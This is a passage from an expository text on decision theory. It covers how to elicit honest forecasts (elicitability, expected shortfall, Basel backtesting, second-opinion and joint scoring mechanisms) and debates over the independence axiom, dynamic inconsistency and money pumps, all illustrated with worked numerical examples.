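A request for "a forecast of the payoff" is ambiguous. The bold project has a mean payoff of 60, but its median and most likely payoffs are both 100. If she fines the predictor the distance between forecast and payoff, the expected fine is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48 for a forecast of 60 and 40 for a forecast of 100, so the predictor reports 100. If she fines it the square of the distance, the expected fine is 2,400 for a forecast of 60 and 4,000 for a forecast of 100, and its best report is 60.

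Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated forecasters who were asked for a single number without being told which summary to give or how it would be scored. A statistician, an optimist and a pessimist forecast a volatile asset price 100,000 times. The statistician knew the process that generated the prices and always gave the true mean, while the optimist always said 5 and the pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, but the pessimist narrowly had the lowest absolute error, and the optimist had the lowest error relative to the forecast. Many businesses judge forecasts by absolute percentage error, which tends to favour forecasts far below the mean or the median. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a single number should either announce the scoring method in advance or name the summary they want and use a score that suits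 it.

### Which summaries she can request alone

A summary is *elicitable* if some payment, based only on the reported value and the outcome, gives the predictor a strict incentive to report the true value. Penalizing squared error does this for the mean, and penalizing absolute error does it for the median. To elicit the payoff that the project has a 10 per cent chance of falling below, she can penalize each unit of overestimation nine times as much as each unit of underestimation.

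Gneiting credits Osband with a simple test that every elicitable summary must pass. If two distributions share a value of the summary, so must every mixture of them. To prove it, suppose that the payment S(r, x) elicits the summary, and that p and q both have the value t. For any other report r,

E_p[S(t, X)] > E_p[S(r, X)] and E_q[S(t, X)] > E_q[S(r, X)].

Under a mixture of p and q, each report's expected payment is a weighted average of its expected payments under p and q, so t still has a higher expected payment than every other report. Since the payment elicits the summary, t must be the summary's true value for the mixture.

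If two distributions both have a mean of 50, any mixture of them also has a mean of 50. Variance doesn't have this property. A certain 0 and a certain 100 both have a variance of 0, but an even mixture of them has a variance of 2,500. Any payment that made the predictor report a variance of 0 for both certain outcomes would also make it report 0 for the even mixture.

*Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014) notes that, under weak regularity conditions, a summary that passes the test is also elicitable. The best-known exception is the mode, or most likely value, of a continuous quantity such as a price. This mode is the peak of the density, and it passes the test because two distributions that peak at the same price still peak there when mixed. But Frongillo and Waggoner, in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, cite a 2014 proof by Heinrich that no payment elicits it. When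 there is only a short list of possible outcomes, the mode can be elicited by paying the predictor a bonus for naming the one that occurs.

### Summaries that need two numbers

She can still get the variance if the predictor reports two numbers. The mean and the average squared payoff are both elicitable, and the variance is the second minus the square of the first. For the bold project, the predictor reports 60 and 6,000, and she calculates 6,000 − 3,600 = 2,400. Each such pair corresponds to exactly one mean and variance, so she can instead ask for the mean and variance together. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) works through this case.

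Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, study how many numbers a predictor has to report before someone can work out a given summary. They call this number the summary's *elicitation complexity*. It is 1 for the mean and 2 for the variance, if the reported numbers satisfy a technical condition. (Without such a condition, a predictor could pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits.) It is infinite for the mode of a continuous quantity.

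She can avoid the second number if she can run the project twice, independently. The mean of half the squared difference between the two payoffs equals the variance, so she can elicit the variance with an ordinary squared-error payment. Two runs of the bold project differ with probability 0.48, and half the squared difference is then 5,000, so the mean is 0.48 × 5,000 = 2,400. Frongillo and Waggoner give a similar example with the sum of squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent runs end in the same way. The planner who only wants to know what will happen values each project by this sum.

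Expected shortfall fails the test too. The bold project averages 20 in the worst half of cases, the same as a guaranteed payment of 20. An even mixture of the two pays nothing with probability 0.2 and 20 with probability 0.5, so it averages only 12 in its worst half. Gneiting proved that expected shortfall is not elicitable for any class that includes all distributions with finitely many outcomes, and saw this as a challenge to its use in finance.

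Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, found a way round the problem. Under mild conditions, a predictor can have a strict incentive to report expected shortfall honestly if it also reports the quantile that marks off the worst cases. For the worst half, that quantile is the median. The payments from earlier sections are enough to show how this works. Let t be the reported median and e the reported expected shortfall, and let

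L = t − 2 · max(t − x, 0).

The expected value of L is highest when t is the median, where it equals the expected shortfall. She can therefore replace utility with L in the payment for an expected-utility maximiser, and pay e·L − e²/2.

| Reported median | Reported expected shortfall | Payment if the bold project succeeds | Payment if it fails | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1,800 | −2,200 | 200 |
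| 100 | 40 | 3,200 | −4,800 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 800 | −1,200 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 450 | −550 | 50 |

Reporting both numbers honestly earns the best average score. This requires the expected shortfall to be above zero, which she can ensure by adding a constant to every payoff. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) explains that variance and expected shortfall both become elicitable in this way because each is the average score that an honest report of a simpler summary would earn.

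A drawback, according to the same thesis, is that she can compare two predictors only on both numbers together. In the last two rows of the table, both reports get the median wrong, and the one with the correct expected shortfall earns less. She therefore can't tell from a predictor's total how good its figure for expected shortfall is.

### Valuations that pass the test

Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues (2014) observe in *Risk Measures with the CxLS property* that decision theorists already knew the property behind the test as *betweenness*. A preference satisfies betweenness if someone who finds two distributions equally good finds every mixture of them just as good. Independence implies betweenness, because under independence, mixing both distributions with a third cannot change how they compare, and the third can be one of the original two. The converse is false, so some valuations other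 than expected utility also pass the test.

The disappointed decision maker values an action at its mean minus the average shortfall below that value. The average gain above the value is therefore twice the average shortfall below it, which makes the value an *expectile*, a summary introduced by Newey and Powell in 1987. Gneiting shows that expectiles are elicitable. She can penalize the predictor by the squared error of its report, and double the penalty whenever the payoff falls short of the report. For the bold project, the predictor then does best to report 42.9, which is the value she assigns to the project.

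The next table applies the test to each valuation by mixing the bold project evenly with a sure payment of the same value.

| Valuation | Value of the bold project | Value of the mixture | Elicitable as one number? | Recommendation rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 60 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Mean–variance | 36 | 34.6 | No | Yes |
| Expected shortfall | 20 | 12 | No | Yes |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | 36 | 28.8 | No | Yes |
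| Disappointment | 42.9 | 42.9 | Yes | No |

A different risk function would rarely help the risk-weighted decision maker. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) considers measures that, like hers, weight outcomes by rank, and proves that only four kinds are elicitable, including single quantiles. Delbaen and colleagues prove that expectiles are the only elicitable *coherent* measures. Coherent measures, which are popular in finance, never assign two positions together more risk than the sum of their separate risks.

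The last two columns of the table measure different things. The payments for convex valuations make the predictor recommend the right project, and their average equals the project's value, but the predictor never reports that value. The disappointed decision maker can learn exactly what a project she has already chosen is worth to her, but no payment always gets her the right recommendation. The proof by Grant, Kajii and Polak mentioned earlier implies that a continuous ranking can have both properties only if it is an expected-utility ranking. This is an advantage of expected utility, though its size depends on the alternative. Under the mean–variance valuation or expected shortfall, a decision maker can learn the project's value by asking for one more number. Under the risk-weighted valuation, she has to ask for the whole distribution. If two different distributions led to the same honest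 report, so would every mixture of them. But she values a mixture at less than the average of its parts, so she could not work out the project's value from the report.

### How bank regulators check forecasts

Banks forecast their own trading losses, and regulators use the forecasts to decide how much capital each bank must hold. The Bank for International Settlements' *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016) announced a shift from *value-at-risk* to expected shortfall. Value-at-risk is a quantile of the losses. At the 99th percentile, it is the loss a bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred.

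The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* now sets capital by expected shortfall at the 97.5th percentile, the average loss in the worst 2.5 per cent of cases. A bank calculates this daily over a base horizon of ten days and must adjust it to a period of stress. That period is the twelve months in which its current portfolio would have lost the most, chosen from a record going back at least to 2007.

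The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* uses one-day value-at-risk at the 99th percentile to check a bank's loss forecasts. Supervisors count the *exceptions*, the days in the past year when the bank lost more than its forecast. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
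| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

In the red zone, the supervisor can also forbid the bank to use its model. Individual trading desks face a similar test. A desk must use the regulator's standard formula instead of its own model if it has more than 30 exceptions at the 97.5th percentile or more than 12 at the 99th.

Another BIS chapter explains the shorter horizon: large trading firms often change their portfolios significantly within a few days, so a forecast for a longer period would no longer describe what the bank held. The chapters on capital and backtesting do not mention elicitability. According to the *Cutting Edge introduction* in the trade magazine Risk.net, critics outside the Committee complained that expected shortfall is hard to backtest because it lacks this property. The magazine adds that methods existed for testing a single model, but comparing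 two was harder.

Carver, in *Back-testing expected shortfall*, reports that regulators considered it sufficient to keep testing value-at-risk. The objection is that this ignores the tail, which was the main reason for changing to expected shortfall. Suppose two banks each forecast a value-at-risk of $10 million and exceed it on two days. If one loses $11 million on each of those days and the other loses $500 million on each, both stay in the green zone.

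The joint score for a quantile and expected shortfall would detect this difference, but it would not make the capital figure testable, because that figure describes a period of stress and most years are not stressed. Elicitability also can't fully explain the current test, because counting exceptions is not a proper score for a quantile. A bank that forecast absurdly large losses would have no exceptions. Banks are discouraged from doing this because a model that exaggerates losses would normally raise their capital requirements.

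### Shorter lists of outcomes

The decision maker can ask for probabilities over fewer outcomes instead of reducing each distribution to one or two numbers. If two outcomes have the same utility u, then p₁u + p₂u = (p₁ + p₂)u, so an expected-utility maximiser loses nothing by merging them. For example, a company that cares only whether a system fails badly doesn't need a separate probability for every technical fault that could cause a bad failure. Merging such outcomes is also harmless under the three cautious valuations, because they depend only on the probability of each utility level.

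Merging outcomes with different utilities is harder, because she has to assign a utility to the combined outcome. If the predictor supplies the correct average utility, expected utility doesn't change. For example, merging the bold project's success and failure into "60 on average" leaves its expected utility at 60. But merging them hides the spread, so the mean–variance decision maker would value the project at 60 instead of 36 and choose it by mistake.

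Without the predictor's help, even an expected-utility maximiser may miscalculate the average utility. In an example from Hudson and colleagues, a buyer choosing between two software systems faces two kinds of success and two kinds of failure, and splits the probability of a merged outcome evenly among the outcomes it combines.

| Outcomes in the forecast | Old system | New system | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
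| All four | 7.60 | 7.45 | Old |
| Successes merged | 7.90 | 7.375 | Old |
| Successes merged and failures merged | 7.40 | 7.75 | New |
| All merged | 6 | 6 | Tie |

The first merger combines utilities of 10 and 9, so averaging them can cause only a small error. The second combines 5 and 0. Because the old system's failures are mostly minor and the new system's are mostly major, valuing every failure at 2.5 lowers the old system's expected utility by 0.5 and raises the new system's by 0.375, which is enough to reverse the choice.

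If all four outcomes are merged, the forecast contains no information, but a buyer who breaks ties by keeping the old system still makes the right choice. Hudson and colleagues therefore distinguish two goals. The buyer could ask for the simplest list that leads to the same decision as the full forecast, which here is the list with all four outcomes merged. Or she could ask for the simplest list that is *settled*, meaning that no further detail would change her decision. The list with only the successes merged is settled, and no list with fewer outcomes is.

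### Paying for a second opinion

A single predictor can't always have a strict incentive to supply either kind of list, so Hudson and colleagues use two predictors. In their *second-opinion mechanism*, the first predictor proposes a list, and the second may split any outcome on that list further. S₁ and S₂ measure the simplicity of the first and second lists on a scale from 0 to 1. The first predictor earns 2S₁ − S₂, and the second loses the same amount. If the extra detail changes the buyer's decision, the first also pays the second 4.

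Suppose lists of one, two, three and four outcomes score 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the first predictor merges only the successes, the second can't change the decision and does best to add nothing, so the first earns 1/3. If the first also merges the failures, the second separates them again, the buyer switches back to the old system, and the first earns 4/3 − 1/3 − 4 = −3. If the first offers all four outcomes, it earns 0. The first predictor therefore does best with the settled list of three.

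The second predictor can also gain by adding detail that misleads the buyer. If the first predictor offers the empty list, the second can split it into success and failure, which makes the new system look better. In a variant for buyers who want only the right decision, the first predictor may add detail in reply and avoids the penalty if the decision changes back. In both versions, the buyer only has to choose an action from each list, not specify a utility function, so she can also value actions by the shape of their outcome distributions.

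Hudson and colleagues first tested the second-opinion mechanism on images of handwritten digits. They trained a model to reveal as few pixels as possible to a second model, the judge, which had to identify the digit. On held-out images, the first model revealed about 35 of 784 pixels on average, and the judge was right 98.6 per cent of the time. In a separate check, only 41 per cent of the selections were settled, meaning that they led to the same decision as the full image and that adding up to 32 pixels chosen to change the judge's answer did not change it. Stricter training raised this to 91 per cent, but the model then revealed about 72 pixels.

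In the second experiment, the language model Claude Opus 5 wrote tests to help a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge which of two programs was better. The judge saw the task and the test results but not the programs. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Insisting on brevity cut this to just under 2 but made the judge less accurate. Prompts that described the mechanisms did better than the ordinary prompts on both brevity and accuracy. One of them produced 2.5 tests on average and led the judge to the right answer 86 per cent of the time. No second model replied in this experiment, so the improvement came from the description alone.

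They also trained eight smaller models with rewards from the second-opinion mechanism. Six then wrote fewer tests. The judges' accuracy fell for seven of the eight models, by 1 to 9 percentage points, but only one fall was statistically significant. The model in that case had cut its tests from 4.1 to 1.8, and its judge's accuracy fell from 94 to 85 per cent.

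## Acting in stages as forecasts arrive

So far the predictor has reported once and the decision maker has acted once, but forecasts often arrive in stages. An engineer may have a rough estimate now and a better one after a site survey next month, and the company can wait for the survey before it commits. The decision maker needs a plan for what to do after each possible report. If she maximises expected utility, the plan that looks best in advance still looks best as the reports come in, but with a shape-dependent valuation she may want to abandon it partway through. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this inconsistency over time is the most widely discussed worry about theories that reject independence.

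### Free news under expected utility

Suppose better plans have raised the bold project's chance of success to 80 per cent. A free survey will move that chance to either 100 or 60 per cent, with equal probability. Should she wait for the survey's result?

I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser never loses by waiting for free news. Let P(s) be the probability of report s, and let EU(a | s) be the expected utility of action a after that report. For any action a that she could choose now,

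EU(a) = Σ P(s) · EU(a | s) ≤ Σ P(s) · max_b EU(b | s).

The equality follows from linearity, since an action's expected utility today is the average of its expected utilities after the possible reports. The inequality holds because the best action after each report is at least as good as action a. The right-hand side is her expected utility if she waits for the report and then takes the best action, so waiting is at least as good as any action she could take now.

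In this example the survey neither helps nor harms her, because she would take the bold project after either result and so expects 80 with or without it. It would help if it could change her choice. If bad news had a probability of one third and lowered the chance of success to 40 per cent, she would switch to the steady project after hearing it, and waiting would be worth ⅔ × 100 + ⅓ × 50 = 83.3.

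The proof assumes that the news costs nothing, that asking for it does not affect how the projects turn out, and that both projects remain available afterwards. A survey that alerts a competitor, for example, could easily be worth avoiding. She must also update her probabilities correctly, which is easy if she can trust the predictor's.

### Paying not to know

If she uses the risk-weighted valuation with the squared risk function, the bold project is worth 0.8² × 100 = 64 without the survey, so she takes it. If the survey brings bad news, the bold project is worth only 0.6² × 100 = 36, so she takes the steady one. With the survey she therefore faces an even chance of 100 or 50, which she values at 50 + 0.5² × 50 = 62.5. This is 1.5 less than the value without the survey, so she would pay up to 1.5 to avoid hearing a free and accurate forecast.

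The table gives the value of each plan before the survey and the value of following it if the news is bad.

| Plan | Value in advance | Value after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Bold whatever the survey finds | 64 | 36 |
| Bold after good news, steady after bad | 62.5 | 50 |
| Steady whatever the survey finds | 50 | 50 |
| Steady after good news, bold after bad | 36.5 | 36 |

In advance, she wants to stay with the bold project whatever happens, but once the bad news arrives, she wants to drop it. This *dynamic inconsistency* explains why she dislikes the survey, because she expects to use the news in a way she now thinks is wrong.

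Her attitude to risk stays the same, but the worst outcome carries a different weight at each stage. Before the survey, the plan to stay with the bold project has only a 20 per cent chance of failure. Compared with switching after bad news, staying gains her (0.64 − 0.25) × 50 = 19.5 from the extra chance of 100 and loses her (1 − 0.64) × 50 = 18 from the chance of nothing. After bad news, the chance of failure is 40 per cent, so staying gains her only 0.36 × 50 = 18 and loses her (1 − 0.36) × 50 = 32.

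The other valuations react differently to the same survey.

| Valuation | Without the survey | With the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 80 | 80 |
| Mean–variance | 64 | 68.75 |
| Expected shortfall | 60 | 50 |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | 64 | 62.5 |

Someone who looks only at the worst half of cases would pay up to 10 to avoid the survey. The mean–variance decision maker welcomes this survey, but she would pay up to 3.5 to avoid one that moved the chance of success to 100 or 70 per cent. The risk-weighted decision maker welcomes some surveys too. If the bold project has its usual 60 per cent chance of success and she gets no further information, she would take the steady project. A survey that moved the chance to 100 or 20 per cent would raise the value of her position from 50 to 62.5.

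Her aversion to news can create a conflict of interest with a predictor she pays by the recommendation rule for her valuation. Under that rule, the predictor's expected payment equals the value of the recommended project at the time of the report. A predictor who surveys first expects 100 after good news and 50 after bad, or 75 on average, while one who reports at once expects 64. The predictor therefore has a reason to do research that she would pay to prevent. She can remove the conflict by asking for a complete plan before the survey and paying for a forecast of that plan's outcome, but then she has to carry out the plan.

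### From refused news to independence

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, showed that anyone who violates independence would sometimes prefer to refuse free news. Suppose someone prefers B to A, but prefers a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportion. Before choosing between the mixtures, she can learn for free whether C will occur. If she learns that it will not, she will choose B. Accepting the news therefore gives her the mixture with B, while refusing it lets her choose the mixture with A, which she prefers. In the example, A is the bold project with a 60 per cent chance of success, B is the steady project and C is a certain 100. Expected-utility maximisers never refuse free news, so, given the other axioms, a person welcomes all free news exactly when she satisfies independence.

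The argument assumes only that she will choose what she prefers at the time, and that she can foresee this. Wakker stresses that it does not assume she will keep to her plans, because that assumption, dynamic consistency, is close to independence itself and would have left the argument without force. The argument also requires that the news not change her desires, and that it change her beliefs only through its content. People refuse medical tests because they fear the result or do not want the responsibility, and Wakker would have the theorist include such reasons in the description of the outcomes. He admits that this can look circular, which was also the worry about redescribing the outcomes to explain Allais's choices.

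Her refusal is a sensible precaution, like leaving a credit card at home, if she knows that bad news will make her do something she now opposes. If she is irrational, it must be because her earlier and later preferences conflict.

Peter Hammond published an argument about that conflict in 1988. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *On The Independence Axiom*, presents it with two premises. *Dynamic consistency* requires her to carry out the plan she prefers in advance. *Consequentialism*, in this technical sense, requires her choice at each stage to depend only on what can still happen. Suppose that after bad news she can have either a certain 50 or a 60 per cent chance of 100. Consequentialism requires her to choose as she would if these had always been her only options, so she takes the 50. Dynamic consistency then requires that she already preferred a plan that includes that choice. The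 reasoning is the same whatever good news would have brought her, so her preference between the two options cannot depend on the rest of the mixture, which is what the independence axiom states.

The derivation is valid, but its premises come close to assuming its conclusion. Someone who thinks that a guarantee or an overall risk matters in its own right has no obvious reason to accept consequentialism, which requires her to ignore outcomes once they have been ruled out.

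Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, tries to manage with weaker premises. The simplest version needs only two:

- *Prospect guidance.* At any point she might reach, she does not follow a plan if she prefers the prospects of another plan available there.
- *Preferential invulnerability.* Rational preferences never force a person to violate a requirement of rationality, in any possible situation.

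The risk-weighted decision maker cannot satisfy prospect guidance once the survey is under way. If she plans to switch after bad news, she prefers another plan at the start, and if she plans to stay with the bold project, she will prefer another plan when the bad news comes. By the second premise, her preferences are irrational.

With a small change to the example, the conflict leads her to lose money. Suppose she can pay a fee of 1 before the survey to commit herself to the bold project. She values this at 63. She foresees that if she declines, she will switch after bad news, and she values that at 62.5, so she pays. She ends up with 99 if the project succeeds and −1 if it fails. She could have had 100 or 0 by keeping her money and taking the bold project whatever the survey found, so she is worse off by 1 in every state. Philosophers call this kind of arrangement a *money pump*.

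This argument does not cover Allais's choices, because someone can make them without violating the weak form of independence it supports. Gustafsson therefore adapts an argument from Howard Raiffa. Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone with Allais's preferences will choose between A and B or between C and D, the four lotteries from his example. With utilities of 0, 50 and 100, she values A at 50 and B at 49.5, and D at 1 and C at 0.6, so she will pay 0.2 for A in the first choice and 0.2 for D in the second. But an even mixture of A and D is the same distribution as an even mixture of B and C: 100 with probability 0.05, 50 with probability 0.5, and nothing otherwise. By following her preferences, she pays 0.2 however the coin lands and gets a distribution she could have had without paying.

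This version adds two premises. The first is that if she strictly prefers one option to another, she still does when the preferred option is made worse by a small enough amount. The second is that she prefers one distribution to another if their equally likely outcomes can be paired so that the first distribution's outcome is better in every pair. Defenders of risk-weighted expected utility accept both. The form of Independence used in the expected-utility theorem requires further premises, including completeness and transitivity. To show why the weak form is not enough, Gustafsson gives a deliberately odd valuation that satisfies it but is not an expected utility. The valuation subtracts the chance of a "cancelling" outcome from the chance of a good one and counts any negative result as zero.

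All of this depends heavily on preferential invulnerability. She may never meet anyone who offers her these choices, and a vulnerability that nobody exploits does her no harm. The survey case is harder to dismiss, since companies regularly face choices like that.

### Four replies and their prices

*Foresight.* She can predict what she will do later and choose now with that in mind, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice. She refuses the survey if she can. If she cannot, she accepts that she will switch after bad news and values her position at 62.5. Her expectations are always correct, but she turns down free information and pays the fee of 1 in the money pump. The pump works because of her foresight, since a decision maker who wrongly expected to stick to her plan would see no reason to pay.

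She can make a *resolute choice*, adopting the best plan at the start and sticking to it, as Edward McClennen proposed in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). She lets the survey go ahead, takes the bold project even after bad news, and gets the full 64. Free news can no longer harm her, whatever her valuation, because she can always adopt a plan that ignores it. The drawback is that after bad news she takes a project she would value at 36 on its own, although one worth 50 is still available.

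*Counting risks already borne.* Machina argued in 1989 that someone who rejects independence has no reason to value the rest of a gamble as if the earlier part had never existed. On his view, when the bad news arrives, she should still count the 50% chance of 100 that she has just lost, because she bore that risk. The bold project is then worth 64 and the steady one 62.5, so she stays with the bold project without going against any current preference.

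Machina's best-known illustration continues the story of the mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat. The child who loses asks for another toss, which by the mother's own preferences would be better than handing the treat to the other child. She can reasonably answer that the child has already had a chance. Fairness explains why that chance still matters, but it is less clear why a company should care about a survey result it did not get. If its manager resigned on the day of the bad news, a successor with the same valuation, forecast and two projects, but no share in the earlier risk, would choose the steady project. Machina's view also requires a decision maker to keep track of every risk that still bears on her choices, so an adviser who knew only her present options could not tell her what to do.

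*Valuing each stage separately.* The arguments so far treat a two-stage gamble as equal to a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, identifies this assumption as part of the setting for Wakker's argument. The decision-maker could reject it and work backwards, replacing each later gamble with the certain amount she finds equally good. Staying with the bold project gives an even chance of 100 or 36, which she values at 36 + 0.25 × 64 = 52. Switching after bad news is worth 62.5, so she plans to switch and does so.

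That makes her consistent, but she now dislikes gradual news even when it cannot affect what she does. Once she has committed to the bold project, it is worth 64 to her if she learns the result all at once but only 52 if she hears the survey first. *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) uses valuations of this kind to model experimental evidence that people are more averse to a risk when they see it resolve gradually. These valuations have some support as a description of people, but if she followed them as advice, she would give something up to avoid a progress report that she could ignore.

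### The 2026 debate on exploitability

*On The Independence Axiom* mainly argues that independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation. It compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to derive from his other axioms before finding that consistent geometries exist without it. Hammond's theorem requires both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, so a decision maker who violates independence can stay dynamically consistent by dropping consequentialism and following her plans resolutely.

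The post at first claimed that foresight gave the same protection. Elliott Thornley replied in the comments that, on the usual definition, a money pump exploits a person if she knows what choices lie ahead and still pays for something she could have kept for free. Foresighted decision makers sometimes do this. The author agreed and added a note that sophisticated choice is exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not.

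Thornley, citing Gustafsson, also raised a dilemma for resolute choice. If the decision maker still prefers the steady project when the bad news comes, she acts against her own preference by following the plan, which seems a poor way to get what she wants. If she no longer prefers it, she has replaced the preferences that resolute choice was supposed to defend. The author answered that a person can have one unchanging preference about the whole course of events, and so prefer at every stage to carry out the plan.

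The answer works only for someone who still cares about the whole course of events. She is then in Machina's position and has to explain why the lost chance still matters to her. If she looks at the two remaining projects after the bad news and wants the steady one, she still faces the dilemma.

The post's own example does not settle the matter. It describes a gambler who follows ergodicity economics and maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth. She is offered a repeated bet that raises wealth by 50 per cent or lowers it by 40 per cent on the toss of a fair coin. Average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, but a typical gambler loses, because one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. She therefore turns the bet down. One commenter objected that someone who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth would also turn it down, and would satisfy independence. The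 author replied that the two rules differ when gains add instead of multiplying, since the growth rule then ranks bets by their mean. But within either setting, the growth rule still maximises the expected value of some fixed function of wealth, so the gambler never has to resist a later change of mind. Another commenter similarly said that the post needed, but did not give, a case in which reconsidering halfway through would favour a different action.

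Two further criticisms apply to resolute choice in general. The first is that dropping consequentialism means giving up money, which is what makes money pumps objectionable. This overlooks that the resolute decision maker gives up 50 for a project worth 36 only after bad news, as part of a plan she rated above every alternative. The more damaging criticism is that resolute choice requires a special moment at which she fixes her strategy, and there is no such moment in real life. If she adopts her plan today, she ignores all the risks that resolved before today, and she might have chosen differently under a plan adopted last year.

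In an earlier comment that supports the post, Scott Garrabrant argued in 2022 that every known argument for utility assumes that people stop caring about possibilities once they observe that these did not happen. His alternative is an *updateless* agent, which chooses a policy from the standpoint it had before making any observations. One reader replied that such an agent can still obey independence when it ranks whole policies. In the survey example, an updateless decision maker with the squared risk function and one who maximises expected utility would both stay with the bold project, so being updateless does not by itself favour either valuation.

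### Planning over many steps

With more stages, even finding the best plan becomes difficult. Suppose she hears five forecasts in turn, each good or bad, and picks one of two actions after each. A plan has to specify an action for every sequence of forecasts she might have heard so far. There are 62 such sequences, so there are 2⁶², or about 4.6 quintillion, possible plans.

An expected-utility maximiser can avoid comparing them. She starts with the last choice, finds the best action in each situation she could then be in, and writes down its expected utility. At the choice before that, she treats those figures as the payoffs, and so on back to the start. If V(h) is the value of being in situation h,

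V(h) = max_a Σ P(h′ | h, a) · V(h′),

where the sum covers the situations h′ that could come next. This takes 62 comparisons. It works for the same reason as Good's proof: her overall expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of the parts, so improving one part can never make the whole worse. For the risk-weighted decision maker, it can. Working backwards, she would replace the bold project with the steady one after bad news and arrive at the plan worth 62.5, missing the one worth 64.

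If payoffs accumulate along the way, even someone who maximizes expected utility may need to keep track of what she has already collected. If her utility is the square root of her total, for example, she prefers the steady project when she has nothing, but the bold one when she has already collected 1,000 (an expected utility of 32.55 against 32.40). She can still calculate backwards, but she has to treat her running total as part of the situation, which multiplies the number of situations to consider. She can ignore past payoffs if her utility is proportional to the total, because they add the same amount to every option's utility, or if it is exponential, because they multiply every option's utility by the same factor.

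Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) proved in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that the mean and exponential utility are the only continuous valuations of total payoff over a fixed number of steps that backward calculation can optimise exactly. This remains true even if the calculation carries the whole distribution of future payoffs from step to step instead of a single number. Both are forms of expected utility, so no shape-dependent valuation qualifies. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025), Marthe and colleagues work within this limit to get good approximations for other measures, such as expected shortfall. They find the best plans for exponential utility at every level of caution, then pick the one that scores best on the measure they care about.

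She can find the best plan exactly for a convex valuation if she keeps a running total. Such a valuation is the highest of a set of expected utilities, so she can find the best plan for each utility function by backward calculation and keep the best result. For expected shortfall in the worst half, these are the functions from the payment rule, one for each threshold t. In the survey example, a threshold of 100 gives the plan of staying with the bold project, worth 60, and a threshold of 50 gives the plan of switching after bad news, worth 50. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott used this approach for expected shortfall in 2011. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), Pires, Rowland and colleagues combine the running total with methods that carry whole distributions, and study which valuations these can optimise. The search over utility functions is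 manageable for expected shortfall and the mean–variance valuation, where she varies only one threshold, but the risk-weighted valuation needs a separate number for each possible level of payoff.

The method finds the plan that is best in advance, so she has to be resolute to benefit from it. If she picks a new threshold after bad news, she will switch to the steady project and lose the benefit of the original plan. She maximises the expected value of a single utility function throughout if she keeps the old threshold. With the squared risk function, the utility function for the best plan assigns utilities of −64, 16 and 96 to payoffs of 0, 50 and 100. These utilities are evenly spaced, so for the rest of the plan she will make the same choices as someone who had maximised expected utility all along.

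## Combining several predictors

A single predictor paid for accuracy has a reason to steer the decision maker towards the most predictable project. If she can consult two predictors, she can remove that reason by paying each of them only for being more accurate than the other. Hudson calls this a *joint scoring rule*. Each predictor receives the score of its own forecast for the action she takes, minus the average score of the other predictors' forecasts for that action:

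payment to i = s(pᵢ, x) − average of s(pⱼ, x) over the other predictors j.

Here, s is a strictly proper scoring rule, pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for the chosen action, and x is the outcome. The payments always add up to zero. With the Brier rule and two honest predictors, each expects 1 − 1 = 0 from the steady project and 0.52 − 0.52 = 0 from the bold one. The steady project is easier to predict, but this raises both predictors' scores equally, so neither gains from it.

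She also needs a rule for what to believe when the forecasts differ. In the simplest version, she believes the forecast she likes best for each action, then takes the action that looks best. The table shows what happens if she maximises expected utility. It assumes that both predictors know the bold project has a 60 per cent chance of success and that both are honest about the steady project.

| A's forecast of success | B's forecast of success | Project she takes | A's expected payment | B's expected payment |
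|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Bold | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Bold | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Steady | 0 | 0 |

If only A understates the bold project, she ignores A's forecast and A loses money. If A and B both understate it, she chooses the steady project, but B could then gain 0.08 by reporting truthfully. The third row is therefore not an *equilibrium*, which is a set of reports where no predictor can gain by changing only its own.

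### Why the best action wins

Hudson's Theorem 2 states that if there are at least two predictors and they all know the true outcome distributions, then in every equilibrium the decision maker takes her most preferred action and every predictor honestly forecasts that action's outcome.

Every predictor expects a payment of exactly zero in equilibrium. A predictor that is honest about every action expects to score at least as well as the others whatever the decision maker does, so it can guarantee itself an expected payment of at least zero. The payments add up to zero, so no predictor can expect more than that.

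Next, no forecast can make an action look better than her best action really is. If one did, she would take an action whose prospects some predictor had exaggerated. Any other predictor could then report honestly on that action without changing her choice, because she would still believe the exaggerated forecast. The honest predictor would outscore the one who exaggerated and expect a positive payment, which the first step rules out. Suppose she has the risk-weighted valuation, and both predictors give the bold project an 80 per cent chance of success. She values it at 64 and takes it. If B now reports 60 per cent, she still takes it because of A's forecast, and B gains 0.08.

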